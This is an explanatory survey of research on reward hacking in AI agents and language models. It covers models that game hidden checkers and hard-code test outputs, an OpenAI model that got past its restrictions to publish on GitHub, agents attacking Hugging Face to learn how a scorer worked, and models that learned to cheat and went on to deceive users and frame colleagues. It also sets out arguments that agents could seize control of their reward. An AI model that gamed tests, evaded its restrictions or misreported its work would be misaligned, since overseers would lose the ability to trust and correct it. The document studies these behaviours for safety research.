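*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models took shortcuts when an honest solution was available. The tasks covered four kinds of work: preparing data and training a small model, searching logs, speeding up programs, and reconstructing records from several files. Each kind had six steps, from reading the input to producing a result that a hidden checker could verify. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring.

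One log-search task took about eight commands to solve honestly. OpenAI's o3 used two commands to find a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copy the answers. Thaman counted this as an exploit even though the answers were correct. A program classified each run as an exploit or not from its log, and Thaman checked 100 of these classifications by hand. Three of the 50 runs flagged as exploits were false alarms, and he found no missed exploits among the 50 that had passed.

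Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, which had the same shortcuts but took more work to complete honestly. The median successful honest run took 23 commands on the harder versions, compared with 12 on the standard ones. Every model cheated more often on the harder versions, including two that had never cheated on the standard tasks. The table shows six of the 13 models.

| Model | Exploit rate on standard tasks | Exploit rate on harder tasks |
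|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

This fits the earlier calculation, in which a shortcut gains an advantage as honest work becomes less reliable. But the harder versions also had misleading extra material, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks, so the number of steps was not the only change.

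Thaman separately tested chains of up to seven tasks, in which each task needed the output of earlier ones. Models seldom cheated in chains of one or two tasks. The rate of cheating rose moderately up to length four, jumped at length five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth task, the first that the checker judges by criteria the agent cannot see. The agent can check its own work on the first four tasks. The chain length and the checker's methods therefore changed together.

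Cheating probably also increases somewhat because a longer chain offers more opportunities for it. An agent with a constant 1 per cent probability of cheating at each step cheats at least once in 1 per cent of one-step chains and 6.8 per cent of seven-step chains. This effect is gradual, so it cannot explain the jump at length five.

The samples were small. Thaman ran five chains of each length per model, or 65 across all 13 models, so the average rate of 8.1 per cent at length five represents about five of those 65 chains. Some other rates are hard to reconcile with the stated design. Thaman reports rates of 0.4 to 0.8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 in each kind of work, but ten instances of a six-step task would give 60 observations, so a single exploit would produce a rate of 1.7 per cent. The large differences between models are more informative than the small ones.

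Thaman made the test environment more secure by restricting access to files, verifying each step and using stricter checks. This reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. The tasks were the same, so most of the cheating depended on opportunities that the designer could remove.

### The effect of reinforcement learning

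DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same architecture and initial training on text. According to Thaman, V3's later training relied mainly on examples of good answers, while R1-Zero's applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. R1-Zero cheated in 13.9 per cent of cases and V3 in 0.6 per cent, and the gap was similar in all four kinds of work.

This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only one thing, because the two models differ in all of their later training. Thaman finds the same pattern at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where models that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning cheated more than others from the same company, but those models also differ in age, ability and safety training.

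In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested the effect of training more directly. They turned the safety gridworlds of Leike and colleagues into text, keeping both the observed reward and the hidden score. Even before training on the tasks, language models earned high observed rewards and did poorly on the hidden score. Some behaviour looked safe because the models misunderstood the task, so models that understood it better could have behaved less safely.

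Reinforcement learning on the observed reward then widened the gap between the two scores. Çağatan and Zhao explain that the models were already competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early and settled on it before discovering a safer one. Unlike with Jueng's +5 agent, more exploration may not be enough here if the unsafe strategy earns at least as much observed reward as the safer one.

### Larger programs and hidden tests

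*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer programming tasks. The agents had to write 30 systems from written specifications, ranging from a program that reads a simple data format to the core of an operating system. The benchmark's reference programs for these tasks ranged from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines.

The agents could run visible tests, each of which checked one feature. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For example, one visible test for a database might join two tables and another might group the results, while a hidden test might require both in one query. Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking as the share of visible tests a program passed minus the share of hidden tests it passed.

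Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap was larger for longer programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Program length left most of the variation unexplained (R² = 0.21).

The number of visible tests did not keep up with the length of the programs.

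| Length of reference program | Average number of lines | Average number of visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

The tests therefore covered a much smaller share of the program in the longest tasks. The larger gap could come from the longer task, the lower test coverage or both.

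The gap also includes failures that few people would call cheating, such as features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. These failures were more common than deliberate exploits, which were rare. In the most extreme case, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, instead stored the correct outputs for the visible tests. Its program passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

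Since each reference program passes every test, no cheat can score higher than a complete honest solution. The software that chose between attempts kept the false compiler because it scored higher than the agent's best honest attempt, which passed only 53 per cent of the visible tests. The faulty database had already reached the maximum score on the visible tests, so the agent could not raise that score by improving it.

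Adding visible tests of combined features reduced the database gap from 35 to 9 points but widened the compiler gap by 25 points. More attempts to improve a program did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often became worse. Zhao and colleagues conclude that better tests help when an agent has the skill to pass them but lacks the information, and can backfire when the task is too hard.

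### Whether more capable models cheat more

Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero cites an audit by Cursor, which makes a programming tool, and ImpossibleBench, both of which mostly found that they do. The exceptions were GPT models in the Cursor audit and Claude models in ImpossibleBench. METR also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite, with smaller gaps for more capable models.

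Much of this disagreement arises because the studies count different things. An agent that programs poorly can have a large gap in SpecBench without ever looking for a loophole, because combining features is difficult. ImpossibleBench uses tests that no honest solution can pass, so greater skill can raise the score only by making cheating easier. In one part of Cursor's audit, another model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 and classified 63 per cent of the successful ones as having retrieved a known solution instead of working it out, an approach that favours agents that search well.

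A more capable model can succeed more often at both honest work and cheating. Suppose a model's honest attempts pass 40 per cent of the time and its shortcuts 30 per cent, so honest work has the higher return. If a better model's honest attempts pass 60 per cent of the time and its shortcuts 80 per cent, cheating has the higher return. If honest success then rises to 95 per cent while shortcuts stay at 80, honest work is better again. The rate of cheating could therefore rise and then fall as models improve, even if training never penalised it.

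Developers also train models not to cheat, and this training can influence cheating rates more than ability does. In Thaman's standard tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 both succeeded about 88 per cent of the time, but o3 cheated in 11.8 per cent of cases and Opus 4.5 never did. A low rate on one test may not carry over to another. The next version, Opus 4.6, often tried to cheat in METR's early MirrorCode tasks.

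The security company Gray Swan compared newer models in a public tracker that it released on 1 December 2026, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
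| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, while some openly released models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. These differences are large, but one overall rate per model cannot show whether longer tasks led to more cheating, or separate the effect of a model's ability from that of its developer's training methods.

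OpenAI's own tests suggest that a newer model can behave better than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags were not a count of reward hacking, and OpenAI notes that a model's awareness of being evaluated limits what such tests show.

Rogero is more confident that capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, using plans with more steps. This could be true even if the rate of cheating is falling, and a model that cheats less often than its predecessor could still do more harm when it does cheat.

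### Whether length is the cause

Three comparisons found more cheating, or a larger gap, in longer tasks. In each, something besides length changed.

| Comparison | What became longer | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman's chains | The number of linked steps | Hidden criteria from the fifth step, and more opportunities to cheat in each chain |
| Thaman's harder tasks | The amount of honest work | Tighter limits, misleading material and more hidden checks |
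| SpecBench | The length of the reference program | Fewer visible tests per line, and more features that had to work together |

These results can help a developer predict where cheating is likely, since long tasks in ordinary use are often also harder to check. They don't show that length alone would have the same effect. To test that, a researcher could add steps that the agent performs reliably and can check on its own, without changing the available shortcuts or the final test. The researcher would then have to measure cheating per step as well as per task.

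None of the three comparisons varied how far ahead the agent optimised during training, the horizon that γ controls. A model can be tested on tasks longer or shorter than those it was trained on. The language-model experiments with MONA varied the training horizon alone, but their tasks had only two steps. A fuller test would train copies of a large agent over different horizons and compare them on tasks that differ in length but are checked equally well.

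### Persistence in a long-running model

OpenAI's report of July 2026 describes problems that appeared when its staff used a model designed for very long tasks, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the limits of its test environment.

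In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the project's public instructions asked for results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. After about an hour of trying, the model got past the restrictions and published its work on GitHub. This may not have been reward hacking, since the model was following the public instructions, one of two conflicting sets. But it does show that a restriction that stopped earlier models can fail when a model has more time and keeps trying.

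OpenAI paused internal access to the model. Its existing tests had missed these failures, so it built new ones from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better, gave users a clearer view of the model's actions, and added a monitor that can pause a run. The monitor reviews the whole run because actions that seem acceptable separately can add up to an unacceptable result.

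OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity and then restored limited access. The report gives no rates, and the model did not necessarily attempt the same unwanted action in each replay. The results therefore support using such a monitor but do not show how often it would fail.

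OpenAI published that report a week after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks by mistake. About 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

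## Whether a trained agent actually pursues reward

Agents that attack a company to learn how a scorer works appear to be seeking a high score. Training favours policies that score well, but this doesn't show how a policy chooses its actions. The agent may represent its reward, or whatever produces the reward, and act to obtain it. It may instead pursue something that accompanied reward during training, such as a clean room or the corner of a grid.

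CoinRun, a simple video game, shows the difference. The agent starts at the left end of a level, runs and jumps past obstacles, and receives a reward for collecting a coin at the right end. Three agents with different goals could all learn to play it perfectly. The table shows what each would do if someone then changed the game.

| Change after training | Agent that seeks reward | Agent that seeks coins | Agent that runs right |
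|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches the coin | Reaches the coin | Reaches the coin |
| The coin moves to the middle of the level | Collects the coin | Collects the coin | Runs past the coin |
| The coin moves, and only a switch now gives the reward | Presses the switch | Collects the coin | Runs past the coin |

If we know only that training favours high scores, we can predict the first row but not the other two. All three agents earn the same return in training, so more training of the same kind would not favour one over another. The last row also assumes that the agent knows about the switch, so a researcher testing for reward-seeking has to change what the agent believes about its reward.

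### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural network agents on levels that a program generated, so the agents could not simply memorise a route. A coin at the right end of every level gave a reward of 10. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, and they generally ignored the coin.

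The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. Their formal definition has two conditions. The agent's reward in the new environment must be low, and its behaviour τ (a sequence of states and actions) must on average satisfy

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

Here p_agt is the probability that an agent pursuing some reward function would show that behaviour, averaged over possible reward functions, and p_dev is the probability that a policy pursuing nothing would show it, averaged over possible policies. An agent that acts at random would fail the second condition.

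The written reward was correct, so the problem came from the training levels. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of them made the agents much more likely to go for it. An agent that ignored the coin could lose reward in at most 2 per cent of its episodes, so a small difference in return was enough to change what the agent learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

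A little variety in training is not always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to that corner. When the researchers scattered the cheese over a region around the corner, the mouse still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

In another maze, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest gave a reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was worth collecting. In the test, keys outnumbered chests two to one, and the agent often collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. It had learned to treat collecting keys, a means of getting reward, as a goal. Suppose there are four keys and two chests, each five steps from the next. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per chest, an agent that uses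 each key as soon as it gets it opens the chests at steps 10 and 20, for a return of 1.72. If it collects all the keys first, it opens them at steps 25 and 30, for a return of 1.52.

These experiments show that an agent can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied reward. They provide less evidence about agents that know how their training works, because these networks received only images of the game and had no information about where the reward came from.

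### Turner's argument

Alexander Turner, who helped to prove the power theorems, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning will not generally produce agents whose main goal is reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. A reward optimiser would press the button itself and leave the rubbish on the floor. Turner's argument that the robot will not become one has four steps:

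1. Reward changes the network so that it acts in similar ways in similar situations. It does not by itself give the agent a desire for reward.
2. Early in training, the computations that lead to reward concern the task, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up.
3. The robot therefore comes to pursue binned rubbish before it understands the button.
4. Once it understands the button, it can foresee that pressing it would train it to press again, at the expense of binning rubbish. It therefore leaves the button alone.

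The first step fits policy-gradient methods, to which Turner later limited the essay, but not agents that choose actions by calculating future reward. The value-iteration agent that blocked the camera pursued predicted reward because its designers built it to.

The second step is plausible for a robot that learns from scratch, but less plausible for a language model, which has been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins. If its reasoning includes "the grader checks only this case" and its answer then passes, reinforcement learning can strengthen that kind of reasoning. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed how the earlier training on text changes the argument.

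The last two steps depend on timing and foresight. If the robot hits the button by accident early on, training will make it more likely to do so again, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands what the button does. The robot must also care enough about its present goal to protect it from further training.

Turner considers the objection that training selects for reward and so should produce agents that seek it. He replies that such training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. Evolution, for example, selected for passing on genes, but people do not mainly pursue that.

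This reply works only if the two always go together, and they don't when graders make mistakes. Suppose a grader misjudges 5 per cent of tasks, accepting only a particular wrong answer on each. An agent that always gives the right answer passes 95 per cent of the time, while an agent that predicts the grader passes every time. Training therefore favours predicting the grader, if an agent ever finds that strategy. Turner also acknowledges that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because they help with every task, while thoughts about rubbish help with only one.

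Another objection relies on proofs that some learning methods eventually find an optimal policy. If pressing the button earns the most reward, an agent trained with such a method must eventually learn to press it. Turner answers that real agents do not explore thoroughly enough for these proofs to apply. Jueng's +5 agent, for example, did not explore thoroughly enough even in a grid of 25 cells.

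### An agent that investigates its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) starts from an agent that has to work out what its reward depends on. The robot might suppose that reward depends on rubbish being in the bin, or only on the signal being sent. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, and if the robot acts on it, the robot has a reason to take control of the signal.

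The robot could test the two ideas by pressing the button itself. Suppose it earns an average of 0.5 per step by binning rubbish, and could earn 1 per step by holding the button if only the signal matters. Let q be the probability it assigns to that possibility. If the signal is what counts, pressing gains 0.5 at this step and every later one, for a total of 0.5 / (1 − γ). If not, the robot loses 0.5 once and goes back to work. The test is worthwhile when

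q / (1 − q) > 1 − γ.

The probability q has to exceed about 9 per cent at γ = 0.9, about 1 per cent at γ = 0.99 and about 0.1 per cent at γ = 0.999. A patient agent would therefore try the button even if it thought the signal was very unlikely to be the goal.

A real agent would behave like this only if it thought of the possibility that only the signal matters, which seems likely for a capable system, and did not dismiss it in advance. The CoinRun agents strongly favoured one of two goals that fitted their training equally well, so another learner might favour rubbish so strongly that it never tries the button. The agent must also give up little reward to run the test. A locked button, or a large penalty for touching it, would raise the value of q needed to make the test worthwhile.

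The main disagreement with Turner is over whether the agent chooses actions to increase whatever it believes its reward to be. A planner built to do this does, but a policy trained to bin rubbish may know exactly how the button works and have no reason to press it. We can't tell from either argument which kind of agent a particular training run produces.

According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that the kind of agent they describe, if capable enough, would compete with people for resources such as energy and win, leaving none for growing food.

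### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI have since tested for reward-seeking in language models by changing what the models believe. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), they call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards affect what it does. They studied four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

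The researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader preferred one coding style and OpenAI's leaders preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round. The documents described only what people or graders preferred and never how a model responded, so the model could not simply imitate an example. If R(G, L) is how often a copy uses style A when the grader prefers G and the leaders prefer L, the gap is

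R(A, B) − R(B, A).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. An earlier version of the method failed because it described only one party's preference, and models inferred the other parties' preferences from it. One model, told that European law preferred a style, concluded that OpenAI's leaders preferred it too.

The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. It usually identified whom each model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

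Across 14 coding tests, the o3 checkpoints favored the grader more strongly as training went on, while the gaps between users, leaders and European law changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did.

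| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing. Most of the gap therefore came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. With that belief, the model usually gave up the task, although it had also learned that the leaders wanted the task finished. This resembles Turner's test of preferring reward to the completed task, but honesty is attractive for other reasons too, and the researchers suspect that their documents made it more prominent in general. Their definition also counts a model that pleases the grader only to protect some other goal.

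Højmark and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The evidence of a rise comes from one training run, and the tasks were mostly short programming problems. Training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. When the method shows no effect, the model may not be a reward-seeker, or it may not have recalled the documents. The checkpoints had no safety training, so we cannot infer from the rates how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave.

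### From cheating to other misconduct

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating. They told models about certain hacks, through invented documents or the prompt, and then trained them on real programming environments where those hacks worked. One hack was to end the program and report success before any test ran.

Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that the models that learned to cheat also faked good behaviour, sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds. Rogero adds that later training on human feedback removed the misalignment from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

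The developers largely prevented this spread by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to hack, but it did not become more misaligned in other ways.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found the same pattern in Llama-3.3-70B, an openly released model trained on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more likely to deceive users, help with misuse or frame a colleague. When the prompt described reward hacking as aligned behaviour, the models also cheated but scored about the same on misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat.

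The written reward and the hacks were the same with and without this prompt, yet the models behaved differently afterwards. What an agent learns from a reward therefore depends partly on how it interprets the rewarded action. One explanation is that a language model has learned from its training text that people who cheat tend to misbehave in other ways, so training it to cheat also strengthens those other tendencies. Hacking on instruction doesn't fit the character of a cheat, so it would not strengthen them in the same way.

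Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model a more favourable view of hacking before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described hacking as a way to help developers find faults. The model came to defend hacking, even in debate, but after it learned to cheat it was more misaligned than without the documents. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without them. Højmark and colleagues' method could have a similar problem because it relies on similar documents, and a model can appear to hold an implanted belief while the training has other, unintended effects.

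Other attempts found less misconduct. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models regularly learned to hack, but wider misconduct varied greatly between tests. One small model invented a violation to frame a human colleague in 65 per cent of trials, yet misbehaved in at most 5.5 per cent of trials on three other tests. Inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit. The version that asked the model to hack had the highest average rate of misconduct, though Golechha and colleagues say the low rates and wide margins of error make this hard to interpret.

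Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, on more varied environments and told them nothing about the hacks. Both cheated often, and GPT-OSS-120b frequently wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, but the researchers found almost no other misconduct. Both models can become broadly misaligned when they learn from examples of bad behaviour, so they are not immune to it. The lack of documents about the hacks, the variety of hacks or the details of training could explain the difference, but nobody has yet separated these possible causes.

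Inoculation prompting also has known weaknesses. Anthropic found that longer training sometimes reduced its effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misalignment until something in the context triggers it, so a model that passes ordinary tests may still misbehave in other contexts.

### A habit of cheating or a drive for reward

Højmark and colleagues applied their method to versions of GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained to hack. On short programming tasks, the hacking version of GPT-OSS shifted towards the grader's preferred way of building lists by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The hacking version of Kimi shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents used in the method never mentioned the hacks, so the researchers think the models had learned a broad tendency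 to satisfy graders.

Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a collection of tricks and some readiness to use them. In unfamiliar environments, the models often tried one exploit and stopped, or did not look for the file that contained the reward function. An agent with a strong general drive for reward should have searched harder.

The two results may be compatible. A model can follow a grader's preferred coding style without extra effort, but finding a new exploit takes effort and skill. A model that has only a weak preference for reward, or is poor at searching for exploits, could therefore adopt the style without finding an exploit. To measure how much a model will give up to please the grader, an experiment could vary the sacrifice required.

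### Arguments that begin from optimal policies

An optimal policy shows which behaviour earns the most under the reward the designer wrote. If emptying dust onto the carpet earns more reward than docking, training can strengthen the emptying whether the robot pursues reward, dust or the motion of tipping out its bag. The designer can fix the reward without knowing which of these the robot has learned to pursue.

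Predicting what the robot will do somewhere new takes more information. When the coin in CoinRun was moved, the optimal policy was to collect it, but the trained agents did not. A trained agent also may not share the discount factor used in its training. The key collector passed up earlier rewards, so a designer who assumed that it weighed delays by γ would have predicted its behaviour wrongly. The guarantee for potential-based rewards is similarly limited because it covers the best policy, not the goal that an agent learns.

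Arguments that an agent will seize control of its reward, such as the one Michael Cohen and others made in *Science*, hold only if the agent pursues reward, or at least finds it useful for something else. The evidence from o3 makes that premise more plausible for some language models, but it does not show that they would sacrifice everything else for reward.

The power theorems apply to whatever reward function an agent's choices happen to maximise, even one that nobody wrote, so an agent that pursues keys could have reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown without valuing its reward at all. Turner's essay includes a similar point from Quintin Pope, that the rubbish-collecting robot would probably want control of the button after all, to stop anyone from using it to change the robot's values.
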